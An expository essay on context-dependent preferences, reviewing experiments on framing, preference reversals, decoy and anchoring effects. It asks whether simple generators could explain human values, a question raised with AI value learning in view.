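# Context-dependent preferences and the search for simple generators of human values

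## Preferences, biases and what would count as a generator

A preference is context-dependent when it changes with the wording of a question, the way a person has to answer it or the other options on offer, while the options being compared stay the same. Psychologists and economists have studied such changes in experiments since the late 1960s. Their results make it hard to say what people want, because the answer can depend on how the question was asked.

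In 2006, for example, the organisers of an economics conference in Nottingham emailed the researchers who had submitted papers to remind them to register. Registration cost $50 more after 10 July. A random half of the researchers read about a "discounted" fee for registering early and the other half about a "penalty" for registering late, with the same dates and amounts. Gächter, Orzen and colleagues (2007) found in *Are Experimental Economists Prone to Framing Effects?* that 67% of the doctoral students registered early under the discount wording and 93% under the penalty wording. The wording made no detectable difference among senior researchers (88% and 81%) or in the whole group of 120. The student figures come from only 45 people and only just pass the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.045), so they illustrate the framing effect but are weak evidence for it.

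The people who received those emails presumably also cared about their families, their reputations, the truth of their results and much else. If a small set of mechanisms could produce both the sensitivity to a word like "penalty" and the variety of things people care about, biases and values would share an explanation, and researchers who want AI systems to act on human values might describe the mechanisms instead of listing everything people want. Otherwise, biases and values are separate subjects, and progress on one need not help with the other.

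### Preference, value and bias

A person has a preference when she ranks one option above another. She may show it in a choice, in a price she states or in a judgement that one option is better. Sotala (2016) points out in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that a preference in economics and decision theory is in effect a function that takes the state of the person and the state of the world as inputs and outputs a decision. This definition doesn't specify how the function works, so economists can model behaviour without knowing anybody's reasons.

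A value is something a person cares about that influences many choices. For example, a person who cares about honesty may prefer one garage to another because of it, and the same value may lie behind hundreds of their other preferences. Usage varies. *Ecological Values Theory* reports an older proposal in psychology that values are the standards people use to judge their own desires, habits and preferences. In reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from reward, the value of a situation is the amount of reward the agent can expect from there onwards.

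Research on AI often treats preferences and values as the same thing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, traces this habit to the assumption that preferences are values in concrete form, and notes that philosophers increasingly doubt this assumption. One of Sotala's examples shows why. In a test of self-control, a child points at either a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and receives the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. An observer who went only by their choices would have to conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

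A bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated norm of rationality. Random errors are not biases because they have no consistent direction. Without a stated norm, we could describe how the students registered for the conference, but we could not call their behaviour biased. The norm economists and psychologists usually have in mind is that a person's choices should fit a utility function.

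### What a utility function requires

A utility function *u* assigns a number to every option so that the person prefers A to B exactly when *u*(A) > *u*(B). The numbers record a ranking and need not measure pleasure or anything else the person pursues. For choices without risk, any other numbers in the same order would represent the same preferences. Some patterns of preference, however, do not fit any utility function.

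The preferences must first be complete, meaning that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that in many everyday cases people neither have nor need complete preferences. A shopper who knows which of five coats she wants can buy it without ranking the other four.

Preferences must also be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. If she instead preferred C to A, her utility function would have to satisfy *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A), which is impossible. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) gives the usual argument that such a cycle is also a practical mistake. If she had A, she would pay a little to swap it for C, then pay again to swap C for B, and again to swap B for A. She would then have A again, but less money.

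The remaining conditions follow because each option's number depends only on that option. The ranking must not change with the description of the options, the response method, or the other items on the menu.

People's preferences can depend on how the options are described, as in a study of lung cancer treatments that Tversky and Kahneman discuss. One group read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and recovery and 34 are alive after five years, while of 100 who have radiation therapy, all survive the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Another group read the same statistics as deaths, with 10 surgery patients dying during the operation or recovery and 66 within five years, compared with no radiation patients dying during treatment and 78 within five years. In the first group, 18% favored radiation, compared with 44% in the second. The effect was no smaller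 among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

The order of people's preferences can depend on how they are asked to express them. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic contrasts this with weighing, where two objects keep their order whether we compare them on a pan balance or weigh them one at a time on a sliding scale. In one experiment he reviews, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer and also stated how much each improvement was worth to them in cash. Forty-one percent of respondents chose the air but put the higher price on the computer.

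If each customer gives every option a number that doesn't depend on what else is on the menu, and picks the option with the highest number, anyone who takes *x* when *x*, *y* and *z* are on offer would also take *x* when only *x* and *y* are. Adding *z* can therefore draw customers away from *x* but cannot bring it new ones, which shops can check. Tversky and Simonson (1993) report in *Context-Dependent Preferences* that enlarging the set can increase an option's market share.

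A defender of utility functions can preserve the conditions by including the context in the option. Someone who drinks coffee on most mornings but tea before a nerve-racking meeting has not contradicted herself, because "coffee before the meeting" is a different option from "coffee". But if any change of context can create a new option, past choices no longer predict future ones, and the theory has no content. Tversky and Kahneman sensibly limit this move by treating two descriptions as the same problem if the person herself, on reflection, would see them as the same. By that standard, the change of drink is consistent, while choosing a different treatment when shown mortality figures instead of survival figures is a bias.

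Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to tell whether people faced the same problem. *Can Small Incentives Have Large Effects?* (Homonoff, 2018) compares two policies in grocery stores around Washington, DC: a five-cent tax on disposable bags and a five-cent bonus for bringing a reusable one. After the tax came in, the share of customers in one county who used a disposable bag fell by 42 percentage points from 82%. The bonus had almost no effect. But 98% of the customers surveyed knew about the tax and only 52% knew about the bonus, so the two groups differed in what they knew as well as in how the incentive was framed. Homonoff calculates that the difference in awareness cannot account for the whole gap between the policies' effects, and she leaves open the possibility that the tax also changed social norms.

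Some of these conditions are also harder to dispute than others. Tversky and Kahneman regard it as a principle every theorist accepts that choices should not depend on how the options are described. Transitivity is open to question, because a person who feels regret may reasonably judge an option by what she had to turn down to get it. Completeness is an even weaker standard, since someone who cannot rank two careers may not have made a mistake. The case for calling something a bias is therefore strongest when rewording the options is enough to change the choice.

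### Three ways a preference can be contingent

Someone who calls a preference contingent claims that it could have been different, and the exact claim depends on which circumstance would have had to change.

A preference may depend on the situation in which someone chooses. *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* reports that shoppers judged ground beef more favourably when its label read "75% lean" than when it read "25% fat". The difference shrank once they had tasted the meat. The term "context effect" applies only to this kind of dependence, which can come and go within minutes.

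A preference may also depend on the person's learning history. In Sotala's example, someone who was assaulted on a particular street may feel afraid at the thought of walking there again, while her neighbour uses the street without worry. Rewording the choice will not make them agree. Each preference may be stable, but it would have been different if the person's past had been different.

Finally, a preference may depend on the biology and culture of the species. Humans find tissue damage and hunger unpleasant without learning to, and an animal that evolved differently might respond to other signals. Culture adds conventions that whole populations share and sometimes revise. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. Once aeroplanes existed, Congress declared the air a public highway, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld that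 decision. Sotala uses the case to show that a bare record of preferences is not enough, because "ownership should extend upwards without limit" gives no guidance about aircraft unless one also knows why people held that view.

Evidence for one kind of contingency is not evidence for the others. An experimenter can test for context effects by changing only a label. She has to compare people with different pasts to test for the influence of learning, different species to test for the influence of biology, and different societies to test for the influence of culture. Framing might not affect a person whose tastes all come from her upbringing, and it might still change an inborn preference.

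### Generators

A generator is a mechanism that, given inputs such as experience and the present situation, produces preferences, values or biases. The mechanism predicts nothing until someone supplies the inputs, as a simple learning rule shows. Let *V* be the number that a child attaches to an activity, and let *r* be the reward she feels on doing it, positive or negative. After each occasion she moves *V* part of the way towards *r*:

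new *V* = old *V* + *a* × (*r* − old *V*)

Suppose *a* = 0.5 and two children, Ana and Ben, both start with *V* = 0 for swimming and have the same innate rewards. Ana swims three times in calm water and enjoys it, with *r* = 1 each time, so her *V* rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. On Ben's first day a wave knocks him over, *r* is −1, and his *V* drops to −0.5. He stays out of the water afterwards, so no later experience corrects it. If both value hiking at 0.25, Ana prefers swimming and Ben prefers hiking, even though they learn by the same rule.

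Rules of this kind can also pass value from a situation back to those that tend to lead to it. Sotala describes a person with a fear of snakes who turns down trips to the zoo, then grows anxious wherever someone might invite her to one, and then about situations that could lead to those. She develops these new aversions without encountering a snake again.

The innate rewards also need an explanation, and evolution supplies one of the same form. Sotala uses a definition from Singh and colleagues. An agent with reward function *r* lives in an environment *e* and produces a life history *h*, which a fitness function *F* scores. The optimal reward function yields the highest expected *F*(*h*) over all the environments in which such agents might live. Organisms cannot observe their own lifetime fitness and so cannot pursue it directly, but natural selection should favour those whose rewards come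 close to this optimum. In this account, natural selection is the mechanism, ancestral environments are the inputs, and innate rewards are the output, which learning then takes as input.

Biases can have generators too. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a white circle still looks white and circular from a sharp angle in dim light, because vision converts what the eye receives into a standard form. People do not automatically do the same with decision problems. If they evaluate options in the form they receive them, and weigh outcomes or probabilities nonlinearly, their choices can depend on the wording, which is a framing effect.

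The learning rule in the swimming example does not explain framing effects, and the missing conversion into a standard form does not explain why Ben dislikes the sea. A single explanation would have to cover both kinds of case without a separate clause for each, because a mechanism with one clause per value is just a list of values.

A few mechanisms can produce many values. The learning rule fits on one line, yet it can attach a different number to every activity a person tries, and working out Ana's tastes from it would require a record of her childhood. The rule is therefore compatible with the complexity-of-value thesis, the claim that no short description captures what humans care about. A generator may also be no easier to study than its products. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (Worley, 2020) proposes to understand values through the process that turns them into behaviour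 and preferences. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in the discussion that he finds it much easier to model humans than to model evolution, and Worley agreed that the generating process is harder to model.

Views differ on whether human values have simple generators. One view is that values are a long list of drives that evolution added separately, for unrelated purposes, so explaining one reveals little about the others. Another is that a few general processes produce nearly all of them. *Values, Valence, and Alignment* looks for the root of human values in valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of experience, while shard theory looks for it in learning from a small number of innate rewards.

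## Experiments in which the context changes the choice

The best-known context effects vary widely in how well they replicate. Some persist when participants can win or lose money, but others disappear when the experiment uses a photograph in place of a number.

### Choosing and pricing

In the late 1960s Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, two psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, noticed that people chose between gambles mainly by the chances of winning but priced them mainly by the amounts of money involved. It should therefore be possible, they reasoned, to find two gambles such that people choose one and put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs made up of a safe bet, which would probably win a modest amount, and a long shot, which had a smaller chance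 of winning a large amount. One pair was:

- Safe bet: 35/36 chance to win 400 points, 1/36 chance to lose 100 points
- Long shot: 11/36 chance to win 1,600 points, 25/36 chance to lose 150 points

The expected value of a bet is the average result of playing it many times. For the safe bet it is (35 × 400 − 1 × 100)/36, or about 386 points, and for the long shot it is (11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150)/36, or about 385. A person with a utility function may prefer either bet, depending on how she feels about risk, but she should ask a higher price for the one she prefers.

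One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, saw this pair three times and chose the safe bet each time. But the lowest price at which he would sell was always higher for the long shot. He asked 400 points for the safe bet every time, and 500, 650 and then 550 for the long shot.

With those final prices, the student could lose points indefinitely. He would pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and sell the safe bet for 400. He would then own neither bet and have 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could start again. The prices suggest that the inconsistency came from overpricing the long shot, which he priced 165 points above its expected value, compared with 14 points for the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who price an attractive bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not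 far enough. This would inflate the long shot's price more, because it needs a large adjustment and the safe bet needs almost none.

The 1971 paper reports three experiments. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of all responses in which choice and price disagreed, with one column for each direction.

| Participants | Price and stakes | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
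|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | Selling price, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 74 students (66 in the results) | Buying price, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 students | Selling price, real money | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Carelessness might explain some disagreement between choices and prices, but it cannot explain this pattern. Suppose that everyone has one true ranking of each pair and sometimes misreports it, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. Let *p* be the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet. Let *a* be the share of responses in which both answers favour the safe bet, *d* the share in which both favour the long shot, and *b* and *c* the two kinds of disagreement. The error rates then cancel out, which leaves

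*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*))

In the first experiment, the right-hand side is 0.295. But *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half, so no single true ranking with random errors fits the data.

In the second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when the safe bet did. The sizes of the losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio of the two prizes predicted which bet would get the higher price (a correlation of 0.55) but not which bet students chose (−0.03).

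The 14 students in the third experiment had good reason to answer carefully. They made each decision three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last. A roulette wheel then generated an offer for each bet, and the student sold the bet if the offer was at least as high as his price and played it otherwise. Under this rule, a student does best by stating what the bet is worth to him. Afterwards, the experimenter interviewed 11 of the students and urged them to remove their inconsistencies. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after seeing how they could lose points in a cycle. The other two insisted that their answers showed how they felt about the bets.

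Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran the experiment at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). In one pair, the safe bet offered an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24. The long shot offered a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5. Both bets have an expected value of 9 chips. Slovic reports that the gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% priced the long shot higher, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet.

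These results worried economists, and two of them, David Grether and Charles Plott, designed experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. They stated this aim in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) and listed thirteen possible flaws, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They paid participants for good decisions, let them say they were indifferent, checked whether they were bargaining over prices, and had economists run the sessions. The reversals persisted. Other economists then raised the stakes or put the cash on the desk in front of the participant, and still found a substantial number of reversals.

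The rate of preference reversals did fall in experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and were penalized heavily for inconsistency. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, compared market and non-market settings in this way. Slovic credits them and an earlier pair of researchers with eradicating the reversals, while Collins and James (2015) say only that the incidence fell. Either way, people can learn to avoid the inconsistency under these conditions, but someone who sells a house once in twenty years doesn't get that practice.

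A reversal could arise because a person's preferences are circular or because she prices bets differently from the way she chooses between them. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these possibilities in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a cash amount set in advance. They looked at the reversals in which this amount fell between the person's two stated prices. Someone who priced the long shot above the cash amount but chose the cash had overpriced the long shot. Slovic reports that reversals occurred at the usual rate of 40 to 50%, and that only a tenth of these were circular preferences. Nearly two thirds came from overpricing the long shot. In a related study, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which people cannot copy directly into a price.

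Preference reversals occur even without risk. In the 1990 study, people also chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, and stated the smallest immediate payment they would accept in place of each. They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but put a higher price on the later one 75% of the time.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman's most famous demonstration, published in 1981, changed how the options were described but not how participants responded. Participants were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group, of 152, chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group, of 155, chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that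 nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

Saving 200 of 600 people means letting 400 die, so both groups faced the same pair of programmes. In the first group, 72% chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% in the second. The gap of 50 percentage points is about twice the one in the lung cancer study. Tversky and Kahneman explained the gap with prospect theory, in which people avoid risks when they think in terms of gains and take them when they think in terms of losses.

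The effect replicates, but it is smaller than it first appeared. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues published the results of Many Labs, which repeated 13 classic and recent experiments with 36 separate samples and more than 6,000 participants. The framing effect was about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 in the original study. If people were otherwise evenly divided between the programmes, an effect of 0.6 would mean that roughly 63% took the certain option under one wording and 37% under the other.

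A more serious objection is that the two wordings may not mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will live. David Mandel reported in 2014 that the framing effect disappeared when the options were worded as "exactly 200" and "exactly 400". If the original participants read "200" as "at least 200", they were answering different questions and their choices were not biased. Chick, Reyna and Corbin replied in 2016 with experiments in which the effect persisted even after they told participants how to interpret the numbers. The dispute does not cast doubt on the finding that the wording changes the answers, but it affects whether the disease problem shows a bias by Tversky and Kahneman's own standard, which is that people should see the two versions as the same on reflection.

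### Adding an option to the menu

Suppose a shop sells a 7 kg bicycle for $3,000 and a 9 kg bicycle for $2,000. Customers have to decide whether the lighter bicycle is worth the extra $1,000. The shop then adds a 10 kg bicycle for $2,200. Nobody should buy this decoy, because the 9 kg bicycle is both lighter and cheaper. The decoy is, however, cheaper than the 7 kg bicycle. In the attraction effect, adding the decoy increases the share of customers who buy the 9 kg bicycle.

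If the shop adds a 12 kg bicycle for $1,000 instead, the new model is a reasonable purchase for someone on a budget, and it puts the 9 kg bicycle in the middle for both weight and price. In the compromise effect, the middle option gains customers at the expense of the others. In an example Simonson and Tversky published in 1992, participants split evenly between a $170 camera and a better one at $240. When another group could also choose a still better camera at $470, 57% took the $240 model, and the rest divided about equally between the other two.

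Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, tested how far the attraction effect depends on presenting products as pairs of numbers. In one experiment 240 people chose between televisions that differed in price and picture quality, with quality rated out of ten:

- Television A: $503, quality 8.0
- Television B: $350, quality 5.5
- Decoy: $339, quality 3.5

The share of people choosing B rose from 33% without the decoy to 57% with it. One proposed explanation is that the decoy makes B look like a bargain. Moving from the decoy to B costs $11 for two points of quality, or $5.50 a point, while moving from B to A costs $153 for two and a half points, or about $61 a point. People who see only A and B have no lower price per point to compare with the $61.

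Instead of quality ratings, other participants saw photographs edited to be more or less sharp and colourful. For them, the decoy reduced B's share from 53% to 35%, though a difference that large could plausibly have arisen by chance (p = 0.07). Frederick and his colleagues repeated the experiment with about 4,000 people who had to answer a question before they could read a web page. Many seem to have clicked at random, since 16% of those who saw the numbers and the decoy chose the decoy. Before any correction for this, B's share was about the same with the decoy (28%) as without it (29%), even among people who saw numbers. The attraction effect appeared only after the researchers subtracted an estimate of the random answers. With the same correction, the photographs again produced no effect.

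Experiments with gambles gave clearer results. When people read the chances of winning as percentages, adding a decoy increased the share choosing the riskier gamble from 14% to 28% in one experiment and from 21% to 37% in another. When they saw the same chances as the shaded part of a wheel, the share barely changed (from 24% to 26% and from 34% to 35%).

Frederick and colleagues also ran 19 studies with products that people could see, taste or recognise, and they found no attraction effect in any of them. In one study, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a powdered soft drink, and some also tasted grape Kool-Aid at half strength. The weak grape drink reduced the share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%. Across all their work, the effect was statistically significant in four of five comparisons that used only numbers, in two of five that combined numbers with pictures or words, and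 in none of 27 where people could perceive or experience at least one attribute directly. They also failed to reproduce the five earlier studies they knew of that had reported the effect with realistic products. A popular classroom example, in which a decoy raised an option's share from 32% to 84%, did not replicate either.

Itamar Simonson, who helped establish these effects, still thinks decoys work in today's markets, with some caveats (Lee, 2014). A decoy can only help an option if people notice that the decoy is worse, and it may do little for someone who already knows which option she wants. These limits could explain some of the null results. In the hotel study, for instance, 13% of people chose the decoy, so its inferiority wasn't obvious to everyone, and many people have firm views about cherry and grape. But the limits don't explain the null results with gambles, because hardly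 anyone in the two wheel experiments chose the decoy, and when people in a follow-up study estimated the chances shown on such wheels, their average estimates were within two percentage points of the truth.

Later work has mostly supported the sceptics about everyday purchases. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020) titled their paper *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) describes the attraction effect as seeming large and replicable until such studies raised doubts about its scope. However, Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth (2021), in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, cite several experiments that found robust attraction effects without using numbers, along with reports of context effects in frogs, honey bees and slime mould.

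Spektor and his colleagues show that presentation can change people's choices even when the numbers describing the products stay the same. When a table lists each option in its own row, people show both the attraction and the compromise effect. When each option has its own column instead, the attraction effect becomes weak or undetectable and the compromise effect reverses. The column layout may make some comparisons easier and others harder, but the main theories of these effects treat the two tables as identical and so cannot explain the difference.

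Deadlines weaken both effects, and a 1.5-second limit combined with hard-to-read attributes eliminates the attraction effect. When people decide at their own pace, their fastest choices tend to go against the option that the decoy should help, and the attraction effect appears only in slower choices. The attraction effect is therefore unlikely to be a snap reaction that people would correct if they thought for longer.

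Context effects also depend on how people learn about the options. In some experiments, people learn the odds of a gamble by watching its results instead of reading them. Spektor and colleagues report that the compromise effect then reverses and that the attraction effect weakens, disappears or reverses. People learn about many everyday options through experience, so the standard experiments may be a poor guide to how menus affect their choices.

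### Prices based on an arbitrary number

In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported that an irrelevant number could change how much people would pay for ordinary goods. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars, and then stated the most they would pay for it. The students knew they might have to buy a product, depending on their answers and a random procedure, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

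Students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and his colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". The overall level of a student's prices depended on arbitrary digits, but the differences between the prices made sense, so someone who saw only one student's prices would find nothing wrong with them.

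Attempts to repeat the result have found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis used the same method in 2012 and found very weak effects on the prices of common goods and none on the prices of lotteries. In another of the original experiments, people stated how much money they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated it in 2014 and found a much weaker effect. A 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides combined 53 studies of anchors and prices and estimated a moderate average effect, smaller than the early studies had reported.

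Anchors have a much stronger effect on factual estimates. Many Labs also asked people to estimate quantities such as the height of Mount Everest after seeing a number that was too high or too low, and found effects at least as large as the original ones. An arbitrary number can easily influence what people believe about an unfamiliar quantity, but the evidence that it can determine what they would pay for something is weaker, perhaps because shoppers already have some idea of what wine and chocolates cost.

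### Which effects hold up

The evidence is strongest for preference reversals. They persisted with real stakes, among casino gamblers, and in experiments by economists who were trying to eliminate them. In the usual experiments, they make up 40% or more of responses, but Lichtenstein and Slovic designed the pairs of options used to produce reversals, so this figure doesn't estimate how often people contradict themselves in daily life. The effect in the disease problem is also reliable, at about half its original size, although researchers still disagree about whether it reveals a mistake.

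Menu effects can disappear when the options are presented differently. A decoy can add 15 or 20 percentage points to the share of people who choose an option when they compare numbers in a table, but it adds nothing when they taste a drink. Arbitrary anchors probably influence what people will pay on average, but they are unlikely to more than triple it, as they did for the keyboard.

A generator of biases would have to explain these differences as well as the effects themselves. For example, a mechanism that made people compare every option with its neighbours would predict attraction effects for soft drinks and hotel rooms as well as for tables of numbers. The experiments suggest that the effects depend a good deal on how easily people can compare attributes or turn them into the kind of answer the experimenter wants.

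## Whether context effects show that people lack underlying preferences

Some psychologists conclude from these experiments that people often have no preference until somebody asks for one. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler explained the idea in 1990 with a joke about three baseball umpires, which Slovic quotes at the start of his review. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, just as people might have preferences the way they have a body temperature, and report them as well as they can. The second calls the pitches as they are, just as people might know their preferences directly, like the multiplication table. The third says the pitches "ain't nothing till I call them". Tversky and Thaler thought the research fitted the third umpire's view best, because people commonly construct their preferences while answering. In *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky (1990) wrote more cautiously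 that people do not always have well-defined preferences and often construct them when asked.

### The sceptical argument

Construction alone is no reason to doubt that people have preferences. Someone who has never memorised 17 × 24 can work it out whenever the question comes up, and she will get 408 each time. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) point out in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that people could likewise construct preferences on the spot and still be perfectly consistent. The sceptic therefore needs evidence that the answers disagree. The argument runs as follows:

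1. A person prefers A to B only if she would rank A above B in all equivalent conditions, whatever the wording, the way of answering or the other options on the menu.
2. Over a wide range of options, people's rankings change between equivalent conditions.
3. Over that range, people have no preferences for anyone to discover.

In a 1988 road safety study described in Slovic's review, participants compared two programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. If the missing figure was the cost of the life-saving programme, which was really $55 million, someone who wrote $40 million evidently thought the extra lives did not justify a cost of $55 million, and so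 should choose the cheaper programme at the real price. By this reasoning, only 4% of the answers favoured the programme that saved more lives. A government that wanted to follow public opinion would therefore choose a different programme depending on which question it asked.

Grether and Plott, the economists who had tried to discredit preference reversals, thought such results might mean that "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices".

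A related argument starts from the usual assumption that people want certain states of affairs, such as good health or world peace. In the disease problem, the state of affairs is the same under both wordings, so a desire for one state over another cannot explain why the choices differ. Some neurons also seem to encode value relative to a reference point rather than in absolute terms. This makes it unclear in what sense people want objective states of affairs at all. It also creates a practical problem for anyone who hopes to give human goals to an AI system, since nobody would want the system to let people die because of how a sentence was worded.

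The point about neurons adds little to the argument. A person can care whether she has $200 or $200,000 in the bank although no nerve connects her to the bank's computers. She learns her balance by reading and inference, and her desires can depend on what she learns. The disease problem is better evidence, but it shows that people's wants are unstable when saving some people for certain competes with a chance of saving everyone. Participants in both groups presumably wanted fewer people to die.

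### Whether a preference has to survive every change of menu

The requirement that a person rank A above B on every menu is too strict as it stands. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gives the example of a dinner guest who finds one apple left in the fruit bowl. She would like it, but she takes nothing because taking the last one would be rude. With two apples in the bowl, she would have taken one. The extra apple reverses her ranking of "an apple" and "nothing", and no utility function over those two options allows that. She likes apples and dislikes being rude in both cases, but taking an apple is rude only when it is the last one.

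In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concludes that an observer cannot tell whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing something about her objectives, values or norms. For example, a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake looks erratic to someone who records only the sizes of the slices, but not to someone who knows about table manners.

We can restore the utility function by including the context in the option, as with the coffee before the meeting. The guest then ranks taking nothing between "taking an apple and leaving one" and "taking the last apple". Without some limit, however, this method makes every possible set of choices consistent. If we label each option with the menu it came from, each labelled option appears on exactly one menu. We can then let *u* = 1 for whatever the person took from a menu and *u* = 0 for everything she left. Her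 choices maximise *u* every time, but the same method would work for somebody who chose by tossing coins. The function also ranks pairs that nobody could offer her, because putting two labelled options on the same menu would change their labels.

Tversky and Kahneman's test of what a person would say on reflection limits the sceptic's argument. The dinner guest would say that manners matter to her, but hardly any patient would say that she cares whether a leaflet counts the survivors or the dead. The sceptic can therefore still use framing effects as evidence, but only by assuming something about what people care about. So the argument that people lack preferences over some options depends on their having fairly stable values about other things.

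The argument that context effects show people lack underlying preferences sets a high standard for having a preference at all. A person who holds two contradictory beliefs still has beliefs, and we would normally say she should revise one of them. Preferences that do not fit a utility function are harder to use in a theory, but they can still exist.

### When the context carries information

In a 1957 example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken when a restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but switches to steak when he learns that the restaurant also serves frog's legs, which he will not eat. A plausible reason is that frog's legs on the menu suggest a skilled cook, and he only wants steak from a skilled cook. He has learned something about the steak, so the two menus are not equivalent for him.

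McKenzie and colleagues argue that many experiments share a flaw, because wordings, default options and menus all give people clues about the options that it would be irrational to ignore. For example, people are more likely to call a half-filled container "half empty" if it used to be full, and more likely to quote a new treatment's survival rate if more patients survive with it than with the old one. A listener who hears "90% survive" can therefore reasonably infer that 90% is good for this illness. In a 2017 study of how people rate basketball players, McKenzie and others found that such inferences were enough to produce a framing effect, and that the effect weakened when they blocked the inferences.

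Defaults can work in a similar way. In a 2006 experiment, participants who read that policymakers had made organ donation the default were more likely to think the policymakers considered donation a good idea and were donors themselves. A third of the undergraduates in that research were unsure whether they were willing to be donors, and so had reason to take advice.

McKenzie and colleagues test whether a context effect is reasonable by asking whether it matches the change in people's beliefs. Sher and McKenzie (2014) did this with two applicants for a job that required an invented programming language. One had a grade average of 3.8 and had written 10 programs in the language, while the other had a 3.1 and had written 70. Participants who saw only one applicant offered a higher salary to the one with better grades, but those who saw both offered more to the experienced one. Nobody could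 know whether 10 programs was a lot, and participants who saw different applicants gave very different estimates of how much experience was typical. The researchers then gave each estimate to a new participant, who evaluated a single applicant. The new participants' salary offers followed the same pattern as the original ones, so the difference in beliefs was enough to explain the apparent preference reversal.

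Inferences can even produce choices that go round in a circle. Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie (2015) asked people to choose repeatedly between pairs of these sound systems, whose features they had made up:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic range | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| Sound depth | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Acoustic power | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Someone who sees only A and B doesn't know whether five units of sound depth is a large difference. Her best guess may be that the lower value is a typical low one and the higher value a typical high one. A then looks good on two features and poor on one, so she chooses A. By the same reasoning, she chooses B over C, and C over A if she has forgotten the earlier pairs.

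A person who changes her mind from day to day could also make such choices occasionally, so the researchers used a stricter test. Let *P*(AB) be the probability that she chooses A over B, and suppose that at any moment she has a transitive ranking, which may vary over time but does not depend on the pair in front of her. Whenever she ranks A above B and B above C, she must also rank A above C. The probability that the first two hold together is at least *P*(AB) + *P*(BC) − 1, so *P*(AC) must be at least that large. Rearranging gives

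*P*(AB) + *P*(BC) − *P*(AC) ≤ 1

Someone who always chose A over B, B over C, and C over A would score 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. A 2011 review had concluded that no study clearly showed violations of this condition, but in the sound system experiment, a third of the participants violated it by a statistically significant margin. In another task, which left out some of the values, more than half did.

These participants may have had a reasonable ranking for each pair and still chosen in a circle, because they learned different things from each pair. The choices alone do not prove that they reasoned this way, because a participant who just counted the features on which each system scored higher would also choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The programmer experiment is better evidence for inference because it measured beliefs separately.

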